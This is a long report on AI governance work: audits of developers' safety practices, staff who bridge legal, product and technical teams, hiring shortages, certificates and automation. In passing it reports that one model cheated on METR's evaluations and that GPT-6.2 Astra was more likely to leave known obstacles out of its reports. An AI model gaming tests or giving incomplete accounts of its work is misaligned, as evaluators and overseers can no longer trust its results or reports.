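Newer measures will create audit jobs at the companies that build AI models. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for audits. California's measure is a registry of auditors. A registry might help, because interviewees in *Auditing Work* couldn't agree on who counts as an auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommended formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them. A registry will be evidence of competence only if auditors must prove theirs to be listed.

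An auditor of a developer's safety practice starts with a commitment, often one the company wrote itself, and looks for evidence that staff kept it. Unlike an auditor calculating a ratio for hiring software, she has no table of applicants and no formula.

In an invented case, a developer promises that a safety group will read every test report before a release. The auditor picks eight releases and asks for the reports, the minutes and the release dates. Seven are in order, but in the eighth the group met in the afternoon and the model had been released that morning. The company explains that the group's chair had read the report and approved the release by phone. The auditor has to decide whether the chair's approval satisfies the promise, and whether to look at more releases. Two competent auditors with the same hiring data should calculate the same ratio, but they could easily disagree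 about whether the developer kept its promise.

Real cases can be harder. To decide whether OpenAI kept its own rule on Critical models in August 2026, an auditor would need to establish what the company knew and when, then judge its safeguards against a standard the company was still writing. She might also find that a company had kept every promise in a weak framework. Evaluators such as METR assess whether the model itself is dangerous, and she could use their results as evidence.

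Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that even New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Those three decisions make up most of an audit of a developer's safety practice. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is a partial model for such audits. Its criteria for New York's law cover governance and risk assessment as well as the ratios, because numbers alone can't capture the effects of bias. Some of the auditors in *Auditing Work* also borrow from general standards for assurance, the profession of checking other people's claims.

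Auditors' independence will probably also be harder to protect. American law bars a company's financial auditor from selling it certain other services, but New York's rules don't expressly stop a bias auditor from selling advice to the same client. There are also only a few large AI developers, so an auditor that lost one over a harsh report would have far fewer potential clients left than one that lost one of New York's thousands of employers.

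## What translating between teams consists of

A reviewer at Mastercard and a bias auditor in New York have different employers, training and legal powers, but both spend part of their time translating between professions. They take something one profession has produced, such as a law, a test result or a sales plan, and turn it into something another can act on. People at Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and the European AI Office do this work too, usually without "translator" in their job title.

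### Five recurring tasks

Translators make vague duties testable by replacing general sentences with examples or numbers that two people would judge in the same way. Anthropic's staff must do this before anyone can label conversations under the self-harm rule. The resulting test always leaves something out. A label such as "allowed, show the banner" omits most of what a clinician knows, and a selection rate omits whether the applicants were qualified. The translator has to decide which omissions are acceptable and explain them to the people who will rely on the test.

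Somebody has to state what a result does and does not support. An evaluator who tells a minister that a model went from three successes in ten attempts to six must add that ten attempts are too few to show how much it improved. The wording matters too, because a caveat longer than the result is easy to leave out when the minister repeats it.

Translating between teams also involves finding out who must decide. Mastercard requires any potentially high-risk use to go to a council of senior leaders. Many companies had no similar rule when Rakova and colleagues held their interviews in late 2019, and one person who raised concerns about fairness kept running into the question "Whose job is this?" Schiff, Rakova and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020). Engineers may feel responsible for the quality of one product and managers for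 revenue, and each group expects someone else to think about the wider harm.

Recording the reasons for a decision is duller work, but people who review the decision later need them. OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's reasons as well as its decisions, so a board member can see what an executive overruled. In the invented Mastercard case, a note that the assistant launched without Polish would be little use to next year's reviewer unless it also recorded that the assistant got 11 of 150 questions about deadlines wrong.

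Finally, translators carry objections back to whoever wrote the rule or supplied the evidence. METR's investigators did this when they told OpenAI about a gap in its first sample of transcripts, and OpenAI gave them a much larger sample. This task is easy to skip because a rule looks finished by the time someone objects, and the translator may have to tell a senior colleague that the rule doesn't work.

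### How people bridge the gap

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of people doing this work inside companies. Its lead researcher, Wesley Hanwen Deng, also led the 2026 review of 161 studies. His team interviewed 17 people for about an hour each, then ran five workshops with 12 people, six of whom they had already interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and included data scientists, engineers, product managers and designers, all of whom had worked on AI fairness with colleagues in other roles.

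They described a common mismatch in which technical staff judged a model by its outputs, while product managers and designers knew what worried customers but not how to test for it. One product manager turned regular team meetings into "co-evaluation" meetings, where everyone looked at how often the model wrongly flagged something or missed it in each of its uses. For every step of building the model, the product staff then had to state a fairness requirement and the engineers had to say how they would meet it. A designer who ran similar sessions drew the links between people's different measures as they talked. The designer said they suddenly understood each other's goals and started to use similar terms.

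A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers to write a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations. Two of the measures it covered show why it was needed. Demographic parity means a system selects the same share of each group. Equalised odds means it catches the same share of true cases in each group and wrongly flags the same share of non-cases.

Suppose a clinic uses software to choose patients for a check-up. Of 100 older patients, 30 have the condition, and of 100 younger patients, 10 do. In both groups, the software finds 90% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients.

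| | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 older patients | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 34 |
| 100 younger patients | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 18 |

The software meets equalised odds exactly and fails demographic parity. New York's impact ratio, which also compares selection rates, would be 18/34, or 0.53. A data scientist could report the same software as perfectly fair or as badly biased, depending on the measure. A doctor could explain that selecting equal shares of each age group is the wrong aim here, because the clinic would have to miss ill older patients or call in more healthy younger ones, but only if someone had first explained the measures to her in terms of patients.

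Other participants in the 2023 study annotated their company's guidelines with examples from their own product, or organised hackathons because engineers already liked them. An engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions from colleagues and wrote a crash course on fairness in their spare time, which the company later gave to all new employees.

Managers often overlooked this work, and most employers left fairness work out of annual evaluations. One researcher described engineers walking out of meetings and leaving someone else to finish the job. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer from the first. Deng and colleagues recruited people who cared enough about fairness to discuss it, mostly from large technology companies, and relied on what they remembered. The study is good evidence of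 what such people try, but the researchers didn't measure whether any product became fairer.

### Attaching new work to old procedures

Some participants gave up trying to introduce a new fairness procedure and added their questions to an existing one, which Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking". One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected them several times. Every team already had to complete a ten-question privacy impact assessment before launching anything, so the data scientist made allies on the privacy team, and together they added fairness questions to the form. Nobody had to persuade the product teams to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking how they could work on fairness too.

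Mastercard similarly modelled its AI reviews on its privacy reviews, with its leaders' support. The arrangement is fragile without that support, and the data scientist doubted that it could last. The participants who added questions to privacy procedures all worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, and a small firm may have no such procedure. Privacy teams have shrunk since then, according to ISACA's survey, so the colleagues who handle the form may have less time for extra questions.

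Other participants made use of engineers' liking for numbers. A product manager rated each model feature from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any team that hadn't analysed fairness, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". People at other companies used similar tactics but worried about them, and one acknowledged that the numbers left out much of what fairness meant to users. A score like this also rewards a team for doing an analysis even if the team then leaves the model unchanged.

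### Explaining in both directions

The wider literature suggests that these misunderstandings are common. Most of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026 report a lack of training, and some describe the mistakes that follow. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting applicants' or customers' sex from the data, even though other details can reveal it. Some ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to claim a model was fair. Others trusted charts they only half understood and explained away a model's suspicious behaviour.

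Data scientists and engineers often have no training in presenting the results of a fairness test to designers, managers or compliance staff. People from law, ethics and design struggle to turn a policy into instructions that engineers can follow. Many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared for this and said their management or policy skills did not carry over. Some also underestimated how long a fairness test takes, so their plans were unrealistic from the start.

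Better documents may help. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a web tool for handing a technical plan to people who aren't engineers. A developer describes the planned system in blocks, one for each stage from defining the problem to collecting feedback. Colleagues then review the blocks with a checklist, checking, for example, whether the chosen measures are enough to judge success. In the full version, they can also invent people the system might affect and have a language model write how those people might react.

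Eighteen practitioners tested the tool in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Each developer wrote three plans for systems based on real AI incidents, one in Google Docs and two in the tool. The product manager and the designer then separately searched each plan for design choices that could cause harm. The Google Docs version came with an established table for thinking about harms, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

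| Tool | Harmful design choices found, average | Likelihood of the harms, median on a 4-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a harms table | 1.9 | 2 |
| Blocks and checklist | 3.7 | 3 |
| Blocks, checklist and invented people | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool had been used to find them. They judged the harms found with either version of the new tool to be more likely than those found with Google Docs, but not significantly more severe.

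The gain is large, although it comes from only 12 reviewers and from ratings by the people who built the tool. The teammates were strangers who worked in separate sessions, and the experiment ended before any developer had to respond. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes developers will accept the feedback. They showed that a clearer plan helps colleagues find more to object to, but they did not test whether anybody would change the plan, and they have not yet tried the tool in a working company. One designer also worried that there was no way to know which of the AI-generated concerns were true or important.

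Most of this evidence describes work before late 2025. Most papers in the 2026 review concern systems that predict or classify, and the review calls for research inside developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Where studies did cover generative AI, designers and policy staff found it harder to understand than older systems. Evaluation results have also become stranger. METR had to explain three very different scores for one model because the model had cheated, and no study in the review covers a similar case. Official documents from 2026 fill some of the gap, but organisations rarely publish accounts of their own misunderstandings.

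### Where the seven cases differ

The tasks are similar everywhere, but the people who do them work under very different conditions.

| Who translates | Power to refuse | Access | Who pays | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's reviewers | Advise; the executives who chair the council can probably stop a project | What product owners report, plus test evidence | Mastercard | Product teams, executives, some bank customers |
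| Anthropic's Safeguards team | Can ban users | Flagged conversations | Anthropic | Its own policy staff; the public sees totals |
| OpenAI's evaluators and Safety Advisory Group | Advise; executives decide on releases | Unreleased models, including versions that rarely refuse | OpenAI | Executives and a board committee; the public sees a system card |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | What developers agree to | British government | Officials, developers, the public |
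| METR | None | What developers agree to, now close to an employee's at Anthropic | Donors | Developers, then the public |
| European AI Office | The Commission can fine a company or restrict its model | Can demand documents and test models | EU | Case teams, the Commission's leaders, developers' lawyers |
| New York's bias auditors | None; the law sets no pass mark | Data that vendors agree to share | The employer | Employers, applicants, city inspectors, anyone who might sue |

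Few translators have both close access and the power to refuse. The European AI Office can seek a fine but often has to rely on a company's own description of its tests. OpenAI's evaluators can examine the model, but executives can reject their advice. Anthropic's enforcement staff have both, but they use them on customers. OpenAI's on-call staff come closest, since they can pause a training run or a test when an alarm sounds, but not a release.

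Who pays for an assessment seems to matter less than who can keep the result private. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, yet OpenAI still had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In New York, employers pay for the audits and can also keep the results private, and some have declined to publish audits they bought.

What a translator writes also depends on the expected reader. A Mastercard reviewer can send a product team a list of seven actions, because the team wants to launch and will read it closely. A New York auditor's summary is supposedly for job applicants, but an employer who fears a lawsuit has little interest in making it easy to understand.

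### Do translators lack skill or authority?

Schiff and colleagues proposed both explanations in 2020, among five reasons why companies' principles don't turn into practice. The first is the divide between disciplines, in which an engineer reduces fairness to a single measure while a social scientist proposes economic changes that no engineer could make. The second is the "many hands" problem, which can also leave ethicists as outside advisers "without real say". The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these explanations.

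If translators lack skill, nobody spots the problem or the person in charge misunderstands it, whereas if they lack authority, the person in charge understands the problem and carries on anyway.

Counting papers doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Deng and colleagues found more than 120 papers that mention too little training and more than 120 in which companies ranked responsible AI below building and shipping products, but these totals show only that each problem came up. The interviewees may also be biased, since it is easier to tell a researcher that managers didn't listen than to admit that your own explanation was confusing.

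The data scientist with the rejected checklists provides better evidence. The company refused the data scientist's questions as a separate checklist, but product teams answered similar ones once they were part of a form required before launch. The data scientist's skill at explaining fairness had probably changed very little, but the questions now had the privacy team's authority behind them. This is one person's story, and filling in a form doesn't fix a product, but a lack of skill doesn't easily explain the difference.

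In older interviews, several people told Rakova and colleagues that their concerns were heard because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered for a responsible AI team said, "More senior people are making the decisions." Eleven of the 26 interviewees did this work in their own time, so they had no official role from which to insist on anything. At the researchers' workshop, the groups that called for a veto wanted one that nobody could overrule. The 2026 review still describes company review boards as rare and often without clear authority.

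In 2026, OpenAI's leaders acted on the first alarming results about GPT-6 Astra within a day, so the evaluators had evidently made themselves understood. In November the company published the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it released the model. Releasing it may have been reasonable, but a clearer explanation of the finding would probably not have changed the decision.

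Skill matters more where the translators already have power. New York's inspectors could have pursued the employers whose audits they read, but they missed nearly all the potential violations that the state's auditors found. Anthropic's policy staff can ban any user, and their mistakes come from vague definitions and wrong flags. The European AI Office can demand a contract, but one of its few specialists has to notice that four days of testing was too short. The companies in regulated industries that required fairness tests rarely assigned them to anyone qualified. The *AI LEGO* experiment supports the same point, because it measured how many problems people found without considering whether anyone had to act on them.

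So the evidence suggests that people inside companies lack authority when an objection would delay a launch, and that people who can already enforce a rule lack skill or staff. The UK institute and METR don't fit either description neatly. Both employ capable specialists, but the main thing they lack is the right to see a model, and better explanations can't give them that.

The shortages of authority and skill are also connected. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, product teams often set the timetable, so people checking for bias had time only for a superficial look. Leaders resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some staff chose other projects with more resources, and others burned out. A company that gives these people no authority therefore tends to lose their skills too, and a training course would not make them stay.

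Regulation can give people who translate between teams some authority. In many of the reviewed studies, practitioners won support by describing their work as necessary for operating in a regulated market. This worked especially well in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Several companies created policies and jobs because they expected a law, before it could be enforced. The possibility of fines through the European AI Office could help a reviewer inside a developer in the same way, even in a year when the Commission doesn't impose any.

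## The skills employers ask for and the skills that are scarce

Employers decide how much authority these people get, but applicants must already have most of the skills. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) gives a detailed count of what employers asked for in 1,143 American advertisements for privacy jobs, collected from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. In many organisations, the privacy team also reviews AI.

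A program gathered 2,254 listings. The researchers kept those with a privacy-related term in the title and a privacy duty in the description, which removed listings that mentioned privacy only in standard notices. A second program then searched the remaining listings for a long list of skills, laws and certificates.

| Term | Mentions in 1,143 advertisements |
|---|---|
| Communication | 1,030 |
| Collaboration | 856 |
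| Leadership | 784 |
| Cloud computing platforms | 599 |
| GDPR, the EU's privacy law | 594 |
| CIPP, the IAPP's best-known privacy certificate | 373 |
| Privacy impact assessment | 107 |
| Python, a programming language | 96 |
| AIGP, the IAPP's AI governance certificate | 16 |

Requests for communication skills may be standard wording, as Yener and colleagues acknowledge, whereas an employer who mentions Python probably needs somebody who can use it. So the 96 is the more informative number, and these figures don't mean that communication matters ten times as much as programming. The figure for cloud platforms suggests that many employers want someone who understands technical systems but doesn't need to program them.

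Artificial intelligence came up in 51% of the advertisements, but only 68 job titles included "AI". Some employers had added AI to an existing job, as in "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The researchers used software to sort the advertisements into 18 themes by vocabulary. AI was among the typical words of three themes, which together covered about a tenth of the advertisements. Far fewer employers seem to have built the job around AI than mentioned it.

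The study can't show how many AI governance jobs exist, because it probably missed those advertised without a privacy term in the title. It also has no comparison group of other professions, so it can't show whether privacy job advertisements mention AI more than advertisements for other jobs do. Employers that list many skills may also hire someone who has only some of them.

### What people in these jobs actually know

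In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) compared 79 job advertisements published between March 2020 and March 2022 with interviews of 14 practitioners, and catalogued seven roles.

| Role | What the advertisements mainly asked for |
|---|---|
| Technical researcher | Programming, research skills, usually a PhD in computer science |
| Data scientist | Data analysis, tests of fairness, some knowledge of AI rules |
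| Engineer | Software development, machine learning |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | Research methods, knowledge of law, facilitation, basic programming |
| Policy analyst | Knowledge of the relevant laws, familiarity with AI |
| Manager | Business sense, understanding of how teams build AI |
| Director | Strategy, policy knowledge, a wide network |

Rismani and Moon conclude that every role requires communicating with varied groups of people. Their evidence is weaker for engineers, because only a few of the eight engineering advertisements asked for strong communication skills. Interviewees said researchers who could combine law, research methods and AI were "very difficult to recruit".

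Most of the advertisements for managers listed a technical degree as preferred. But most of the five managers interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy, and had taught themselves about AI ethics. Five people are too few to describe a profession, but their backgrounds show that employers sometimes hire people who don't match the advertisement.

The catalogue predates current work on testing language models. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* has newer figures, from the job board of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each advertisement with its main skills. Of the 3,654 advertisements, 215 came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and these are a reasonable guide to what an employer of evaluators wants.

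| Skill tag | UK AI Security Institute (215) | AI developers (645) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 54% | 37% |
| Software engineering | 33% | 39% |
| Policy | 39% | 14% |
| Information security | not among the figures given | 49% |

About a fifth of the institute's advertisements combined research with software engineering, which fits its habit of advertising for engineers and scientists together. The developers' advertisements include many jobs protecting the company's own systems, so the 49% doesn't mean that half of all safety work is information security. The tags also leave out secondary skills, such as explaining a result to an official.

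Only 44 of the 3,654 advertisements on this board had a legal tag, and most of those also had a policy tag. In the privacy study, by contrast, "Privacy Counsel" was the most common title. Lawyers will probably find more openings at companies that use AI, or at regulators, than at specialist AI safety organisations.

### A search for reviewers

Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) is a recruiter's account of a search that year. A global technology services company wanted a small group of temporary consultants to check each of its AI uses against its policies, much as Mastercard's reviewers do. The company asked for lawyers who knew something about technology, compliance or data protection.

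The recruiter searched in India, across privacy, cybersecurity, regulatory policy and data governance, and found only a handful of people already doing exactly this work. They were at one of the big accounting firms and at IT companies, and the more experienced ones were expensive. Most of the lawyers the recruiter met knew the law well and were competent in either technology or risk management. The shortlist came mainly from privacy and risk work, because someone who has written privacy impact assessments already knows how to question a product team. The client then trained its new consultants thoroughly before giving them live cases.

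The search was difficult partly because most suitable people had permanent posts and the company was offering a fixed-term assignment. Later searches went much faster, so the shortage was also partly due to the recruiter's inexperience in knowing where to look.

### How large is the shortage?

In the summary of the IAPP's 2025 report, 23.5% of respondents named finding qualified AI professionals as a challenge, but a chart in the report puts the share at 31%. The IAPP doesn't explain the difference, but the chart may cover only respondents whose organisations were working on AI governance. About 77% of respondents' organisations were, and 31% of that 77% is roughly 24% of everyone. If that is the reason, 31% is the better figure for organisations that had tried to do the work.

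Even 31% is well below the 49% who said their organisation didn't understand AI. Only ten of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no additional staff for AI governance over the following year. On average, respondents expected to need about ten more people, but only 8% of organisations were recruiting for AI governance roles. Many organisations were presumably planning to give the work to existing employees.

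The share of organisations that were hiring rose with their AI governance budget, from 6% of those with under $100,000 to 38% of those with more than $5 million. A survey like this doesn't separate employers who can't find people from employers who can't afford to recruit. One department can have both problems. ISACA's *State of Privacy 2026* (2026) describes technical privacy roles as harder to fill at a time when privacy teams are shrinking.

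High pay could be a sign of scarcity. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025 for the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. Median pay was $123,000 for people working only in privacy, $151,800 for those working only in AI governance, and $169,700 for those doing both. Technical AI governance staff in the technology sector had a median of $221,000. But people who do both jobs may earn more because they are more senior or work for richer companies. The medians also combine countries with very different wages, so they are a poor guide to what a particular applicant should expect.

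### Plenty of beginners, few supervisors

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence up to April 2026, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in technical safety research in 2026. That is at least five times the number of safety staff Glass.ai found at four leading developers. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the fellows are unlikely to be weak candidates.

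Yet organisations still struggle to hire. MATS Research, which runs one of the fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out why. The main reason they gave was a shortage of senior people who can supervise juniors. If a senior researcher can supervise three beginners, an organisation with ten senior researchers can take on only thirty beginners, however much money it raises. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and identify them mostly through colleagues who have worked with them.

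BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same thing. Its interviewees wanted people who could run a project alone from the start. MATS and BlueDot both train newcomers, so they have an interest in finding gaps that training could fill. A surplus of beginners goes against that interest, which makes the finding more believable.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) summarises a survey of leaders in the field. The people they found hardest to hire included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. The European AI Office has to recruit from this last group because of its citizenship rule.

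The MATS interviewees said candidates for governance jobs most often lacked direct experience of government. They described technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies existed, how a legislature differs from an executive, or how officials make rules. But MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found little recent public evidence on governance hiring, and the most comprehensive post on the subject dated from 2023. The evidence for a shortage of governance staff at these organisations is therefore weaker than the evidence for a shortage of researchers.

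Employers may be causing some of the shortage. A reader commenting on *AI safety is maturing* argued that the field can't define what its organisations need, so it writes the wrong requirements and screens out people it should consider. Some evidence supports this. Recruiters for general operations jobs have reported hundreds of applicants and almost nobody suitable, which could mean that the applicants were weak or that the job description was badly written. The Legal 500 recruiter advises companies to specify the work before writing the advertisement.

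The field may also be looking for experienced people in too few places. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examined 403 consultancies with about 3.3 million employees and estimated that roughly 1,100 of them had strong machine learning research skills, with a plausible range of about 250 to 3,200. The researchers then approached 97 firms about a work trial in technical AI safety. Twenty applied, eight took part, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. The trial was small and the eight firms were a selected group, but it found capable teams that a fellowship programme would have missed.

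### Specialists or people who work across fields?

Rismani and Moon's interviews support hiring specialists. The job advertisements they read asked for several disciplines at once, but the people in the jobs had usually specialised in one or two and learned to work with the others. Rismani and Moon warn against looking for "ethics unicorns", other researchers' term for software developers who can supposedly solve the social problems too. Specialist knowledge matters most when something is wrong. A lawyer who has taken a short course in statistics might accept a developer's claim that four days of testing was enough, and METR's staff had to know their tests well to notice that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating.

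Small organisations have good reasons to want breadth. The IAPP notes that large companies can divide AI governance among several jobs, while smaller ones look for one person who can cover law, risk and technology. A privacy team of five may have no engineer to ask. Caveats can also get lost each time work passes between specialists. Nearly half of the policy advertisements on the 80,000 Hours board also had a research tag, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions unpublished data showing high demand for people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

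The disagreement mostly comes down to whether a colleague can check the work. The European AI Office puts a lawyer and a technologist on the same case, so neither has to be good at the other's job. A lone reviewer at a hospital has nobody to catch her mistakes in statistics, so she needs to know enough to recognise when to pay for outside help. Very few people are expert in everything on a small employer's list. The lawyers in the recruiter's search are a more realistic model. They have one strong field, a working knowledge of another, and an employer willing to teach the rest.

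### Certificates or open entry?

The IAPP, which issues the AI governance certificate, wants AI governance to become a profession with recognised qualifications. Its paper *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* bases this case on the history of privacy work, where demand grew enormously once regulators required organisations to appoint qualified people. Yener and colleagues cite a 2016 forecast that the GDPR would require at least 75,000 data protection officers worldwide. A later estimate put the number at about 500,000 in Europe alone. If the law required AI governance officers, employers would need a way to recognise competent ones.

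New York's bias audits are a better argument for standards than the one the IAPP makes. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed contained an impossible impact ratio. An employer who hires such an auditor may not know enough to notice the error, and applicants who rely on the audit can't check it. A basic exam for auditors would probably have kept such mistakes from reaching the public.

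Employers don't seem to be insisting on certificates yet. The AI governance certificate appeared 16 times in the privacy advertisements, against 373 for the main privacy certificate. The AI certificate is much newer, and these were privacy jobs, so its count has probably risen since summer 2025. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, however, only 13% named a lack of professional training or certification as a challenge, one of the lowest shares for any challenge listed. The recruiter in India counted both certificates in a candidate's favour but put most weight on experience.

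Certificates also test the knowledge that is easiest to write down. The MATS interviewees said that people learn much of governance work, such as political timing and how to build trust with opponents, only by doing it under supervision. When assessing researchers, they trusted a recommendation from someone they knew over credentials or interviews. Relying on recommendations is unfair to excellent candidates who know nobody in the field, while an exam is open to anyone who can pay the fee. But a compulsory qualification designed by privacy lawyers could shut out the clinical psychologists and security engineers whom Anthropic needs to write and enforce its rules.

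Kanthasamy and Jones found that people with an IAPP certificate generally earned more, and those with several earned more still. They accept that this doesn't prove cause and effect, but still think it reasonable to conclude that better-qualified employees tend to be more valuable. The survey doesn't support that conclusion either, because at least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, which left a small comparison group, and because rich employers are more likely both to pay well and to pay for exams. A fairer test would follow people with similar jobs and compare those who took the exam with those who didn't.

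Compulsory standards make most sense for auditors, because strangers rely on their reports, and less sense for a reviewer inside a company, whose colleagues see her work every week and can judge it.

### How much of the work will AI take over?

AI already does some safety and governance work. Mastercard automates assessments of low-risk uses, Claude rates its own conversations for misuse, and METR's investigators had AI agents search transcripts that were too numerous for people to read in six days. Much of the remaining work is also reading and writing, such as comparing a product description with a policy, drafting test questions and summarising results.

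The people MATS interviewed expect this to go much further. Some teams at leading developers said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. A reader asked MATS how well its 2024 report had held up, and the reply was that nobody had formally checked, so these forecasts have no track record yet.

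In one experiment, however, no AI model passed the work trial that five of the eight consultancies passed at least conditionally. The researchers published that result in March 2026, before models such as GPT-6 Astra appeared, so it may already be out of date.

The need to check the output is a more lasting obstacle. METR's investigators, for example, had to catch mistakes that their own agents had made. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but using it to judge a closely related model would still be awkward because both may have the same faults. Some duties also need a person, however capable models are. A council wants to question whoever recommends a launch, and a regulator wants a named person to answer for it.

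How much time AI saves therefore depends on who checks its work. In a hypothetical case, an impact assessment takes 20 hours: 12 for reading and drafting, and eight for talking to the product team. An AI system does the reading and drafting in minutes. An experienced reviewer needs three hours to check the draft, so the whole job takes her 11 hours. A beginner might need ten hours to check it properly, which saves only two, or might approve it in half an hour and miss an error.

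MATS heard about the same pattern in programming, where senior engineers spotted and corrected badly designed AI code, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. If that holds for governance work, automation will reduce demand for beginners, who are plentiful, and increase demand for experienced people, who are scarce. It could also make the shortage worse over time, because future supervisors can only come from today's beginners. Employers could have beginners do some assessments by hand first and then compare them with the AI's version. That would be slower than letting the AI do everything, but it would teach beginners to recognize its mistakes.

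### What to learn first

Newcomers have to show they can do the work before anyone pays them to do it. The leaders in Barnes's survey strongly recommended publishing projects, and the cases described earlier give newcomers plenty to practise on.

A lawyer should start by learning how AI systems fail and how to read a test result, because the recruiter's candidates already knew the law but varied in how well they understood technology. Privacy impact assessments are the easiest way to move from legal work into AI governance. A good first project would be to recalculate the ratios in a published New York bias audit and note what the auditor left out. The arithmetic is simple, and many of those audits contain errors. A certificate may help a lawyer get an interview at a company, but she should check the job advertisements in her market before paying for one.

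Engineers, especially those who have done some research, already have the skills that evaluators' employers advertise for. An engineer who wants to move into governance first needs to learn how officials make decisions and what powers they have, because the MATS interviewees found this knowledge missing in technically strong candidates. He could write a one-page note for a minister on GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons, then ask a friend outside the field what she would do after reading it. The note has failed if she thinks the model can work alone for 270 hours. An engineer who prefers to stay technical could consider information security, which was the most common tag on the developers' advertisements.

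Someone with a policy background may need less extra training than she expects. Barnes's respondents thought one to three years of general policy experience was enough to start having an impact, and several said a short course or fellowship could supply the AI knowledge needed for jobs outside technical research. But the advertisements Rismani and Moon collected for researchers in policy and the social sciences asked for basic programming and data analysis, so she should learn enough statistics to explain what a handful of test attempts can show. A graduate with no government experience should get some first, through an internship or a junior post, even one unrelated to AI.
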